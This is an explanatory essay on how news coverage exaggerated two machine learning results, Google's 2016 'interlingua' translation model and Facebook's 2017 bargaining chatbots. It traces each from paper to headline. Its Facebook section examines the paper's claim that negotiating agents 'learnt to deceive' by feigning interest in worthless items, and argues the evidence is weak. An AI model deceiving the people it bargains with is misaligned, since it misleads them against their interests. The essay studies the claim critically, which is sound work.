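# How exaggerated press coverage of machine learning results shapes beliefs about AI risk

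## From research paper to public belief: the steps and the terms

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs improve from examples or by trial and error. News reports sometimes state its results more strongly than the researchers did. In the summer of 2017, for instance, readers in many countries saw a story that Facebook had shut down robots for inventing a language, under headlines such as The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down* (2017). The story came from a sentence in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper on teaching programs to bargain: "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". The researchers gave this as their reason for keeping one of the two programs fixed.

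### The steps

A research result usually passes through seven steps on its way to public belief: the experiment, the paper, the announcement, the first news report, the copied reports, the reader and the policymaker. At each step someone decides what to keep, and people at later steps mostly see only what was kept.

Researchers leave out much of what they see in an experiment, and what they do write up is not neutral. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, a 2024 paper on hype among AI researchers, gives the example of a 2017 paper that called its Go-playing program "superhuman" and said it worked "without human knowledge", although people who understood the game had designed it. In context, "without human knowledge" meant that the program had learned from no human games. That is a fair technical point, but a journalist who read only the title would have a hard time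 guessing it.

The announcement is what the researchers' institution publishes about the result for outsiders, such as a university press release or a company blog post. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, point out that scientists help the press office draft most university press releases and approve them before they go out. In AI the institution is often a company promoting its own work. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, complained in The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) that company articles have "the look and feel of journalism" but little of its scepticism. Facebook's blog post announcing the bargaining programs repeated the paper's remark about divergence and added the clause "as the agents developed their own language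 for negotiating".

The journalist who writes the first news report usually works from the paper or the announcement and chooses what to present as news, which may be a side remark. Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic built a story on what she called "a buried line" in Facebook's report on the bargaining programs, in a passage quoted in Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017). Writers of copied reports often work from an earlier news story instead. On 1 August 2017, The Express Tribune's *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they started 'chatting'* (2017) described programs that "appeared to be chatting to each other in a strange language", and The Independent's article used the same eleven words. If the earlier story omits a limitation of the research, the copied reports will omit it too unless someone goes back to the paper.

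Some readers now learn about research from chatbot summaries. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The chatbots generalised beyond the evidence much more often than human summarisers did. All ten models are now out of date, though the newer ones tended to do worse than the older ones.

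Policymakers read the news too, but they also hear directly from company heads and expert witnesses, so the steps do not always happen in order. Elon Musk warned US governors about an "existential threat" from AI on 15 July 2017, about two weeks before most of the chatbot headlines, according to the fact-checking site Snopes. Public records are the main evidence of how policymakers interpret what they read and hear. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines one such record, the US "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024.

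### Exaggeration, framing and plain error

An exaggeration is a claim about a result that is stronger than the claim in the original paper or record. This definition compares two texts without judging whether either is true. Sumner and colleagues used the same baseline for health news and pointed out that a story counts as accurate if it faithfully repeats a paper's overstated result. They also noted that when a paper is too cautious, a stronger claim in the press may be justified but still counts as exaggeration. They thought overstated papers were the more common problem, so their counts of exaggeration were probably too low.

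Anyone who has both texts can look for three signs:

- A missing caveat, meaning that a limit in the paper has gone from the later text. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, saw hints of an interlingua, a representation of meaning that is the same whatever language the sentence came from, but added that "Not all models show such clean semantic clustering". The company's blog post, by Schuster, Johnson and Thorat (2016), *Zero-Shot Translation with Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, reported "a sign of existence of an interlingua" without the exception.
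- An added cause or motive. Sumner and colleagues imagine a study that finds a correlation between stress and drinking wine, and a news story in which wine causes stress. In the chatbot story the addition was a motive, alarm among the researchers; Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told Snopes "There was no panic".
- An added event that did not happen. Lewis's team stopped some runs and changed the scoring, which is routine. Nobody shut the project down.

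These signs overlap with the finer scheme in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024), which compared findings in papers with the same findings in news stories and tweets, and coded them for causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. Dropping a caveat typically makes a finding sound more certain and more general. Sensationalism concerns tone, so a sensational report may still claim no more than the paper. The scheme doesn't cover invented events, presumably because the study compared single findings and not whole stories. In one example, the news version is both stronger and weaker than its source. The paper reported a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and adolescents' dieting. The news version widened this to parents and kids and described the conversations as a cause of eating disorders,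 but hedged the claim with "could".

People disagree a good deal when they make such judgements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, Wührl and colleagues' annotators scored about 0.2 for causality, certainty and generality. Sumner and colleagues' coders, who followed a detailed protocol and spent three to four hours on each set of paper, press release and news, scored 0.88. The two groups coded different things, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but written rules and time seem to account for much of the agreement.

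Framing means picking out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more noticeable (Entman 1993, quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). Some readers learned of the bargaining paper from *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), and others from IBTimes UK's *Facebook taught AI to negotiate, compromise like humans*, a headline that ended "and then it started to lie". The second headline sounds much worse, but it hardly goes beyond the paper. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive", because the programs sometimes feigned interest in a worthless item so that they could later give it up as a concession.

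A plain error gets a fact wrong without making the result sound stronger. The Independent, for example, dated Google's interlingua result "Earlier in 2017", but Schuster and colleagues had published it on 22 November 2016.

None of the three signs reveals when a word stays the same from paper to headline but changes meaning. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025), which advises language researchers on talking to the press, notes that specialists use "learn", "read" and "predict" without implying thought, but outsiders may take them to imply it. This use of "learn" goes back to a 1959 paper by Arthur Samuel on programs that play checkers. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) is more critical and treats such wording as actively contributing to hype, which it defines, after the philosopher Placani, as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". The suggestion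 that the wording is strategic is hard to test, since a researcher who writes "learn" may just be using the standard term, but readers can misunderstand it either way. This definition of hype is narrower than exaggeration, which also includes making a system sound more dangerous than the paper did.

### AI risk, and why a false story can push belief either way

AI risk is harm that AI systems may cause. Among present harms, Wilson lists disinformation, chatbots that respond harmfully to people with mental illness, bias against minority groups and loss of privacy. The main future concern is that people might lose control of advanced systems. Some scholars regard this as a threat to humanity's existence, while others find the idea implausible or ill-defined. A story about chatbots with a private language is relevant only to loss of control, not to other harms such as fraud.

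Such a story can raise fear, but it can also reduce it, because a reader who later learns that the shutdown never happened may discount the next warning, even a sound one. A story that oversells what a system can do may also lead people to trust it too much.

A false story can also move attention from one risk to another. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that stories about extinction divert attention from present problems such as discrimination. But on his reading of the research, Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, says most coverage is largely positive and led by industry sources. Such coverage would lead readers to fear AI too little, if it affects them at all. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) describes public talk that swings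 between utopian hype and apocalyptic dread while often neglecting tangible harm. These claims are about coverage and public talk, and showing an effect on readers' beliefs would require evidence about readers.

### Four machine learning terms

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies numbers by adjustable weights, called parameters, and passes the sums to the next layer. The smaller translation models of Johnson and colleagues had 255 million parameters.

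A network's internal representations are the numbers it computes between input and output. Google's model represented each fragment of a sentence as a list of 1,024 numbers, and researchers can compare such lists to see which inputs the network treats alike. Nobody can read the meaning of a list directly from its numbers, so any statement about what it means is an interpretation.

Training sets a network's parameters. The network repeatedly produces an output, and each time a procedure measures how far that output is from the desired one and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that shrinks the gap. Lewis and colleagues first trained a network on 5,808 bargaining conversations between people until it could predict fairly well, word by word, what a person would write next.

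Reinforcement learning is training that makes a system's actions more likely when they lead to a higher score. In the bargaining task, two programs divided up books, hats and balls, and each program's score was the value of the items it got, up to ten points. After each deal, training made the words a program had used more likely if its score was better than usual, and less likely if it was worse. Because the score doesn't depend on grammar, nothing keeps the programs using English unless researchers add something that does.

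### What each kind of evidence can establish

A case history arranges the versions of one story by date. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, did this for the chatbot story, from Facebook's blog post of 14 June 2017 to the headlines at the end of July, and questioned one of the journalists involved. A case history can show at which step a claim entered the story and sometimes who copied whom. It cannot show what readers believed. It also cannot show how common such failures are, because people write case histories about stories that went wrong.

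Researchers can measure how often exaggeration occurs with an observational study, in which they code a large sample by fixed rules without intervening. Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases issued by 20 British universities in 2011 with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They could count exaggerations and see whether exaggerated news tended to go with exaggerated press releases, but they could not show that one caused the other. As they noted, a paper whose wording invites overreading could lead to exaggeration in both, even if no journalist read the press release.

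In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with nine British press offices and 312 press releases. They randomly assigned each release to get suggestions for claims that matched the evidence, an explicit statement about cause and effect, both, or only a trivial change of synonym. Because only chance separated the groups, a reliable difference in the resulting news is an effect of the suggestions.

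In practice, press offices could refuse the suggestions, and many of the untouched releases were already careful, so comparing the groups as randomly assigned understates the effect of careful wording. Comparing releases by their final wording avoids this problem but loses the benefit of randomisation, because whatever made one office more careful than another may also have affected the news. The trial also randomised press releases rather than people, so it provides no evidence about belief. A survey experiment can test effects on belief by randomly assigning respondents to read different texts and comparing their answers. It can show that a text changed those people's answers, usually minutes after they read it, but not that the same story affects people who scroll past it in daily life.

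An ordinary survey measures what people believe when they are asked. Wilson cites a 2023 Pew Research Center poll in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. If the sample is representative, such a poll shows how common a view is at one date, and repeated polls show whether it is becoming more common. These results don't explain why people hold the view. A worried respondent may have read about runaway chatbots, lost work to software or seen *The Terminator*.

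## Google Translate's "interlingua", 2016

Eight months before the chatbot headlines, several news sites reported that Google Translate had invented a secret language. The research behind the story was mainly about running a translation service with fewer models. Johnson and colleagues at Google posted their paper on 14 November 2016. Schuster and two other members of the team described it on Google's research blog on 22 November, and headlines about a secret language were appearing by the next day.

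### One model for many languages

Google Translate covered 103 languages at the time. Translating between all of them would take about 10,000 models if each model handled one pair in one direction. Each of Google's newest models had an encoder, which turned every fragment of the source sentence into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which wrote the translation one fragment at a time. At each step, a mechanism called attention computed how relevant each source fragment was and added up the encoder's lists in those proportions. The decoder used the sum, called a context vector, to determine what to translate next.

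Johnson and colleagues kept this design but changed the training data. They pooled example translations from several language pairs and split the text into word fragments from one vocabulary shared by all the languages, usually of 32,000 fragments. They put a marker at the front of each source sentence naming the language to translate into, so an English sentence paired with its Spanish translation began with a Spanish marker. They added no marker for the source language because the context almost always made it clear. They then trained a single set of parameters on all the pairs at once.

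Using one shared model saved a lot of computing but slightly lowered translation quality. Twelve separate models had three billion parameters in total. One shared model with 255 million parameters did the work of all twelve, with scores 5.6% lower on average, and a shared model with 650 million parameters narrowed the gap to 2.5%.

Because the marker is part of the input, a user can combine it with a sentence in a way that never occurred in training. The researchers trained one model only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, then gave it Portuguese sentences with the Spanish marker. The model wrote passable Spanish, though they had expected it to fail completely. They called this zero-shot translation. It works only if the training data included the first language as a source and the second as a target.

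### What the scores showed

The researchers measured quality with BLEU, the usual automatic score for translation. It counts how many of the machine's words, and sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in a human translation of the same text, and it penalises output that is too short. An identical text scores 100. A good translation that uses different words scores badly, and scores for different languages are not comparable, so scores are useful for comparing two systems on the same test.

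| Route from Portuguese to Spanish | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| Older phrase-based software, through English | 28.99 |
| Two neural models, through English | 30.91 |
| Neural model trained directly on Portuguese–Spanish examples | 31.50 |
| Zero-shot: shared model trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish | 21.62 |
| Zero-shot: shared model trained on both pairs in both directions | 24.75 |
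| The same two-way model after a little direct training | 31.77 |

The better of the two zero-shot results scored a fifth lower than neural translation through English, and also lower than the phrase-based software that Google was then replacing. Zero-shot translation was attractive because it took half as long as going through English. The shared model was also a good starting point for further training. With less than about a tenth of the usual Portuguese–Spanish data, it matched the model trained directly on that language pair.

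Portuguese and Spanish are closely related, so the test was easy. In a later version of the paper, Johnson and colleagues added a test from Spanish to Japanese, where zero-shot translation scored 9.14, about half the 18.00 for translation through English. They took this as proof that the method works even between unrelated languages, which is true in the sense that the output was better than nothing.

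### The picture and its exception

The researchers had two reasons to suspect an interlingua. The first was that the two-way model scored about three points higher than the one-way model, although its extra examples had Spanish as the source and Portuguese as the target, the reverse of what the test required. They believed this could happen only because the shared design had let the model learn a form of interlingua.

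The second reason was a picture of the model's context vectors. The researchers took a model trained on English–Japanese and English–Korean examples and collected 74 sentences in all three languages. The model translated each version into the other two languages, which made 444 translations. A third of these were between Japanese and Korean, a pair that was not in its training data. Each step of each translation produced a context vector, 9,978 in all. The researchers plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which shows high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours close. They used one colour for each sentence, whatever its language, and the points fell into clumps of a single colour. One clump consisted of translations of a sentence about the stratosphere, with all three source languages mixed together.

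So the model's internal representations depended heavily on a sentence's meaning and much less on its language. The picture can't show how close to identical the representations were, because t-SNE distorts distances. The picture also shows only one model.

Johnson and colleagues got a messier result from another model, which they had trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, like the model that scored 21.62. When they drew the same kind of picture from 153 sets of sentences, one large cluster consisted mainly of zero-shot translations from Portuguese to Spanish, well away from translations in the directions the model was trained on. Other zero-shot translations were mixed in with those.

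To find out whether the separate cluster mattered, the researchers measured how far the vectors of each zero-shot translation lay from those of a translation in a trained direction, and compared that distance with the BLEU score. The correlation was -0.42, so more distant translations tended to score lower, and distance accounted for a little under a fifth of the variation in scores. This is some support for the idea that a shared representation helps, but it also means that the model did not have one for many sentences. They wrote that the significance of the separate cluster needed further investigation.

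The caveat was already in the paper's first version, dated 14 November, so journalists could have reported it. That version included the separate cluster, the correlation and the Portuguese–Spanish scores, and lacked only the Spanish–Japanese test.

### From "hints" to a "secret language"

In their blog post, Schuster and colleagues showed the clean Japanese–Korean–English picture but left out the separate cluster, and the exaggeration at this step came from that missing caveat. They also gave no scores. They called the translations between Japanese and Korean "reasonable", but the paper has scores for those languages only to and from English. Their phrase "sign of existence" was not much of an escalation, since they had already claimed "strong visual evidence of a shared representation" in the body of the paper.

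TechCrunch, Wired and New Scientist covered the research, and other sites followed. Bayle (2016), in *Google’s AI translation tool creates own secret language*, credited TechCrunch for the story. Goetting, in *Don't Freak But Google Researchers Discovered Their AI Translation Tool*, told readers of the hardware site HotHardware not to panic. Davies (2016), in *Google AI translation tool starts to teach itself*, made fun of the alarm, assuring readers that the system was not hiding "evil intentions from its human masters". Early in 2017 Gil Fewster wrote an excited essay for freeCodeCamp, a site for people learning to program. In February the World Economic Forum (2017), which runs the Davos meetings of business and political leaders, published *Google's AI translation tool seems to have invented its own language*, though this does not show whether policymakers read such pieces.

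| Date | Source | Words for the finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 November 2016 | Johnson and colleagues | "hints at a universal interlingua representation" |
| 22 November 2016 | Schuster and colleagues | "a sign of existence of an interlingua" |
| 23 November 2016 | Bayle | "its own secret internal language" |
| 24 November 2016 | Goetting | "its own secret language we humans do not fully understand" |
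| 28 November 2016 | Davies | "would appear to have created its own language" |
| Early 2017 | Fewster | "invented its own language to help it translate more effectively" |
| February 2017 | World Economic Forum | "constructed its own language" |

Most of these writers hedged somewhere, but they tended to drop the hedges as they went on. Goetting began with "may have accidentally (or not so accidentally), sort of, kind of" and ended by stating flatly that Google's AI had created a secret language. The World Economic Forum's article likewise moved from "It appears" to a closing statement that the system had created something "with no human direction".

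"Language" is the most misleading of the headline words. The interlingua was a pattern in the numbers that one half of a program passed to the other half. It had no words, and nobody used it to communicate. Translation researchers had long used the term for a method in which a system first converts a sentence into a language-neutral form. "Secret" is even less justified, since Google published pictures of the interlingua, although nobody could interpret the numbers directly.

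There is some truth in "no human direction", because nothing in the training score rewarded the model for representing different languages in similar ways. But the engineers had chosen to make one network of limited size handle every language pair, which pushes the network to reuse what it can. Fewster went further and attributed a motive to the software, writing that it had "determined over time" that a new language was the most efficient solution.

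Some reports made a different mistake. Silicon UK's *Google AI Creates Its Own Universal Language For Smart Translation* described a system that could translate languages it had "no prior knowledge of", when only the pairing was new to it. SiliconANGLE's *Google Translate can understand words it doesn’t actually know yet* (2016) made a similar mistake in its headline. Together, small changes of wording also made the system sound as if it had a mind. Schuster and colleagues had written that they took "a peek into the system". Firstpost, an Indian news site, wrote that engineers "peeked into the mind of the artificial intelligence". An undated article, National American University's *Google’s AI Translation Tool*, presented the story as a glimpse of programs that begin "thinking for themselves".

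Several writers also said that the interlingua had improved the translations. Goetting said it made them "more accurate and natural", and Silicon UK and Fewster made similar claims. But the translations that depended on an interlingua scored lowest of all those that Google's neural models produced in the test. The writers probably confused the interlingua with Google Translate's switch to neural networks in September, which did improve its translations that autumn. Schuster and colleagues may have encouraged the confusion by ending their post with a remark about "improved quality" in the multilingual system, which was by then in public use.

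The claim perhaps sounded plausible because the shared model did improve some translations. When trained to translate several languages into English only, it beat the separate models by up to 1.27 points on language pairs it had trained on. In other arrangements, it often did slightly worse. In the paper's abstract, Johnson and colleagues wrote that the method "often improves" quality, but Slator, a translation trade publication, left out "often" when it quoted them.

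Bayle, Goetting, Silicon UK, Davies, Fewster and the World Economic Forum all left out both the scores and the separate cluster. Most of them quoted the blog post at length, and Goetting linked to the paper. They seem to have relied on the post for caveats, and it had none. Unusually, Fewster later added notes to the essay, conceding "I've exaggerated the idea of this as an 'intelligent' system" and pointing readers to experts' comments. By then the story had spread beyond the essay, and in the summer of 2017 coverage of Facebook's chatbots cited it as a precedent.

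### What later research found

The idea of an interlingua has held up better than Google's evidence for it, though mostly in a different kind of system. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work on dedicated translation models like Google's, which are fairly small and trained mainly on paired translations. Researchers usually had to build an interlingua into these models deliberately, which reduced quality somewhat. Models that shared everything across languages did worse than models that kept some parts separate for each language. These findings fit the 2016 model with the separate cluster better than the one in the blog post.

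Large language models, by contrast, train on general text in many languages and learn to translate along the way. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku "sometimes thinks in a conceptual space that is shared between languages". *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) summarises the finding as shared concepts in the middle layers and language-specific features in the early and late ones.

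Researchers can now test this by intervening in a model, which gives much better evidence than a picture. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal numbers while it translated one word, say "mill", between several pairs of languages, and averaged them. They then had the model translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, but replaced its internal numbers with the averages. If the model writes "moulin", the French for "mill", the averaged numbers must carry a meaning that isn't specific to any of the languages they came from.

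They tried this on 256 pairs of nouns at 26 stages in the training of EuroLLM, a small European model. For most language pairs, the overwritten model produced the intended word at least as often as ordinary translation did, even early in training. The results were weaker for output languages with less training data, such as Russian. Some of the apparent gains came from a change in which words the model chose. Given the French "avocat", the altered model chose "attorney" over "avocado", because most languages use separate words for the two and averaging across languages had removed the ambiguity. The experiment covered only single nouns, and whole sentences may work differently.

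Brinton and colleagues tested the idea on sentences, using models with three and eight billion parameters. They reasoned that if a model translates through a shared representation, its skill in each language separately should predict how well it translates between them. Scores on multiple-choice questions in each language accounted for 74% of the variation in BLEU translation scores for Llama-3.1-8B and 51% for Aya-23-8B. Including an interaction between the two languages explained almost no additional variation. Because this is only a correlation, they also disabled the ten components that contributed most to correct translations into each language. This harmed translation about twice as much as disabling random components. The models also got worse at answering questions in a single language, so at least some of the same components serve both tasks.

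In one experiment, they trained Llama further on text that was mostly in Xhosa, a South African language, and included no translations. Its BLEU score from Xhosa to English rose from 16.84 to 24.81. Training on paired Xhosa and English sentences raised it to 24.88. With the smaller model, training on unpaired text produced about 73% of the gain from paired sentences. These results would be hard to explain if the model needed a separate route for each pair of languages. However, the experiment started with an already trained model, whose original training data may have included many translations.

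Researchers disagree about how neutral the shared space is. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) finds that it is largely centred on English, though models differ. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) finds grammatical concepts shared across very different languages and suggests that concepts, rather than English words, may link languages inside a model. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), researchers trained a model on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, and a shared space still formed. The lean towards English therefore probably comes from training data that is mostly English.

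The sharing is also incomplete. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examines how models from five families make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. The researchers found that languages partly share the machinery for this, especially when both mark agreement on the verb, and described the sharing as "neither uniform nor fully language-agnostic". *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that languages are largely separable inside a model, with more overlap between similar ones. Brinton and colleagues think models probably combine an interlingua with other ways of translating.

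## Facebook's negotiating chatbots, 2017

In Facebook's experiment, two programs sent each other messages, and the messages stopped looking like normal English. This story therefore started with more truth in it than the one about Google's interlingua, which was a pattern of numbers inside one program. But Lewis and colleagues were studying bargaining. They wanted programs that could haggle with people, and the odd messages were a nuisance that they took steps to avoid.

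### The bargaining task

Each bargain was over five to seven items, a mixture of books, hats and balls. Both sides saw the same items, but each had its own private values for them. All the items together were worth ten points to each side, and the researchers chose the values so that the two sides could never both get all ten. After exchanging messages, each side separately reported the split it thought they had agreed on. Both scored zero if the reports conflicted or if they ended without a deal, which the rules allowed after ten turns.

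The researchers collected examples by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, 15 cents a conversation to bargain with each other, plus five cents for a perfect score. The workers reached a deal in 80.1% of the 5,808 conversations and averaged 6.0 points. The network trained to imitate them wrote fluent English but was "overly willing to compromise".

The researchers made this imitator tougher in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The agent practised in 4,086 simulated conversations against a copy of the imitator whose parameters stayed fixed. After each conversation, the training procedure gave every word the agent had written some credit or blame, which made the word more or less likely in future:

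credit = 0.95ⁿ × (score − average score so far)

Each word's credit depended on how many words came between it and the end of the conversation. The last word got full credit, and a word 20 places earlier got about a third as much.

The other addition, dialogue rollouts, worked during the conversation. Before sending a message, the agent drafted ten candidates, simulated five ways the conversation could end after each, and sent the candidate with the best average score. It could simulate endings because the network had learned to predict both sides' words.

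### Why the words drifted

Because the score ignores grammar, an agent keeps writing English during reinforcement learning only if English helps it win points or if something else in the training makes it do so.

A fixed partner helps keep an agent's language close to human language. The partner has learned only from human conversations, so a message unlike anything a person would write is likely to confuse it and spoil the deal. This pressure weakens when both agents learn. Suppose one agent happens to repeat a phrase in a conversation that ends well. Training reinforces the repetition along with everything else the agent said, so the agent will repeat itself more often. Meanwhile, the partner is learning from the same conversations and can get used to the repetition. After enough rounds, the two may still strike deals using messages that people can't follow. Lewis described much the same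 process to Snopes, saying that the team rewarded the agents only for reaching their goal and that "after thousands of conversations with each other" they used words in ways people wouldn't.

Lewis and colleagues therefore kept the partner fixed. They also made one update on the human conversations after every four reinforcement learning updates, which pulled the agent back towards the way people write. A little drift remained, which they measured with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. On people's messages, the imitator's perplexity was 5.47 and the reinforcement-trained agent's was 5.86. They called this, too, "a divergence from human language", but cautioned that it might reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English. The paper has only one sentence on the version in which both agents learned,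 with no measurement or sample messages.

Because the agents practiced against a fixed model that imitated people, they learned tactics that worked on that model, such as rewording the same demand every turn. People reacted to those tactics quite differently.

This did not surprise specialists. Lewis and colleagues cited two papers from earlier in 2017 in which agents invented languages by design. Ryan Lowe, then a research intern at OpenAI, told The Register that drift was a "very general phenomenon" among agents that work together. Their tasks are so narrow that something like Morse code is often more efficient than English, and grammar doesn't appear unless someone teaches it.

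### What the company's version changed

The best-known claim that Facebook's blog post of 14 June 2017 added to the paper is that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". This is stronger than the paper but not absurd, since Lewis later told Snopes that the agents had a simple language "in some sense". The post also explained that the researchers had trained the system on humanlike language to prevent this, so a careful reader could not have concluded that anyone had shut the system down.

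The company's claims about how well the agents bargained were more exaggerated, and hardly anyone noticed. In the paper, Lewis and colleagues had four versions of the agent negotiate with people. The scores below count a failed negotiation as zero.

| Who bargained with a person | Agent's average score | Person's average score | Deals reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitator | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
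| Imitator with reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitator with rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Imitator with both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent with both additions did best on the deals it reached, averaging 8.0 points to the person's 7.1. But it reached a deal in only 57.2% of conversations, compared with 76.5% for the plain imitator. People often chose to take nothing rather than give in to a partner that wouldn't move. Lewis and colleagues reported this and listed it as a problem for future work.

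Facebook wrote in its blog post that people sometimes give up on a negotiation, but its model "negotiates until it achieves a successful outcome". This may mean only that the agent never walked away itself. Even so, the post presents the behaviour that drove people away as a strength, and it doesn't mention the lower rate of deals.

Facebook also wrote that the performance of its best agent "matched that of human negotiators." The agent averaged 4.6 points against people, who averaged 4.2. Both sides did worse than two people bargaining with each other, who averaged 6.0 points each. The comparison is rough because the conversations between people came from the earlier data collection rather than the same test, but the gap is large.

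Facebook omitted a caveat from a third claim. It reported that most people did not realise they were talking to a bot, and took this as a sign that the agents had learned fluent English. In the paper, the researchers disclosed that they had told the workers their partners were human. That makes the result much weaker evidence of fluency, particularly in short negotiations over items such as hats.

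### Did the agents learn to deceive?

The paper's boldest claim is that the agents "*learnt to deceive* without any explicit human design". Facebook was more restrained in its blog post. It described agents that feigned interest in a worthless item and called this a tactic "that people use regularly", without using the word "deceive".

Lewis and colleagues reported "numerous cases" in which, on their reading, an agent pretended to want something so that it could give it up later. In the one they printed, two hats were worth five points each to the agent, and four books and a ball were worth nothing to it. The agent first asked for the hats and books and offered the person the ball. The person refused, the agent asked for the hats alone, and the person accepted. The agent got its maximum of ten points and the person got six.

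The agent could have asked for the books without any plan to concede them, since both of its offers were worth exactly ten points to it and asking for things it had no use for didn't lower its score. It may also have copied human bargainers, most of whom open by asking for more than they expect to get. The agent never claimed that the books were valuable. Taken literally, the only false statement in the exchange came from the human, who complained that the ball "is not going to give me anything", although it was worth two points to that person.

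The researchers argued that people in the training data were generally honest, so imitation alone would seldom produce a deceptive message, and the behaviour would have to come from pursuing the score. Rollouts are a possible mechanism. The agent chooses each message by simulating what the partner might reply, so it might pick an inflated demand if the simulations that followed tended to end in good deals.

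The paper doesn't compare how often the imitator and the tougher agents demanded worthless items, or whether those demands led to better deals. That comparison would distinguish the two readings. Without it, the evidence shows that agents sometimes asked for things they didn't need and then gave them up. It doesn't show deceit as Lewis and colleagues describe it, which requires forming a hypothesis about what the other side believes. The agent simulated a partner's words, but nothing in the paper shows that it represented a partner's beliefs.

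TheWrap reported in *Facebook Project's Artificial Intelligence Rivals Human Dealmakers* that bots had discovered on their own that lying can work. This fairly represents the paper's claim, so any overstatement came from the researchers.

### How a changed setting became a shutdown

TheWrap's story was also an early source for the idea that the researchers "had to pause the experiment" when the agents' language diverged. Neither the paper nor the blog post mentions a pause. At this stage a pause was a reasonable guess at what "fixed" might mean in practice, and the June coverage was mostly curious in tone.

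The famous exchange between two agents called Bob and Alice appears in TNW's *Facebook’s AI accidentally created its own language* (2017), dated 19 June but edited later, and in LaFrance's follow-up in The Atlantic on 20 June, which survives as Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). It is in neither the paper nor the blog post. Bob's messages are strings like "i can i i everything else", while Alice's begin with "balls have zero to me" and repeat "to me". IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* reports that Facebook gave some of the chatter to Fast Company, and LaFrance had been talking to a spokesperson for the lab, so Facebook probably released the exchange itself.

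The spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in a deal, though LaFrance remarked that Alice never seemed to budge. She also put questions to the linguist Mark Liberman, who published his full answers in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017). He thought "language" was a reasonable word in the loose sense of "machine language". But he doubted that the agents' version of English was like a new human language, and he called it "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident".

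On 14 July the design section of Fast Company, a business magazine, ran a story by Mark Wilson asking whether people should stop AI from inventing languages they can't understand. The story included the Bob and Alice exchange and interviews with Lewis and Dhruv Batra, a co-author of the paper. Wilson correctly explained that the team made the change because it wanted bots that could talk to people. He also gave later writers two details to use. One was the subheading "Then they stopped it", which Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* quoted two days later. The other was Batra's example that if he says "the" five times, a listener might take it to mean five copies of an item.

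Two weeks later, Digital Journal had a story based on Fast Company's under the headline *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language*. The story was circulating by 28 July. The body of the article describes no shutdown. It also presents Batra's illustration as a finding, saying the researchers believed the exchange showed the bots working out how many of each item to take, although no one had published a test of that.

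Fear entered the coverage at about the same point. Two copies of the opening paragraph of Digital Journal's story differ in one sentence. In a blogger's repost, *Researchers @ Facebook shut down AI that invented its own language* (2017), the team shut the system down after realising that it no longer used English. In the copy that EEJournal (2017), an electronics site, posted on 28 July, the team did so because of worries about losing control of AI. It's unclear who changed the sentence or which version came first, but the version about losing control existed before the big wave of coverage began. IFLScience's *Facebook AIs Develop Their Own Language That No Human Can Understand* (2017), from the same day, said the AI was shut down because it was too good at its job.

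The fact-checking site BOOM traced how the story later spread to Indian outlets. Inquisitr published its version on 29 July, and Tech Times followed on 30 July with a link to Inquisitr. The Indian news agency IANS then cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from IANS. BOOM's account is accurate but starts too late, because Digital Journal had reported a shutdown before Inquisitr did.

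The IANS text, as it appears in Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand*, is pieced together from other coverage. It quotes Tech Times by name, and its sentence about bots that "began to deviate from the scripted norms" matches a TNW article from six weeks earlier almost word for word. It also says the shutdown came "days after" Elon Musk called Mark Zuckerberg's understanding of AI limited. They quarreled on 24 and 25 July, more than a month after Facebook published the research. The wrong order made the chatbots look like prompt evidence against Zuckerberg's optimism.

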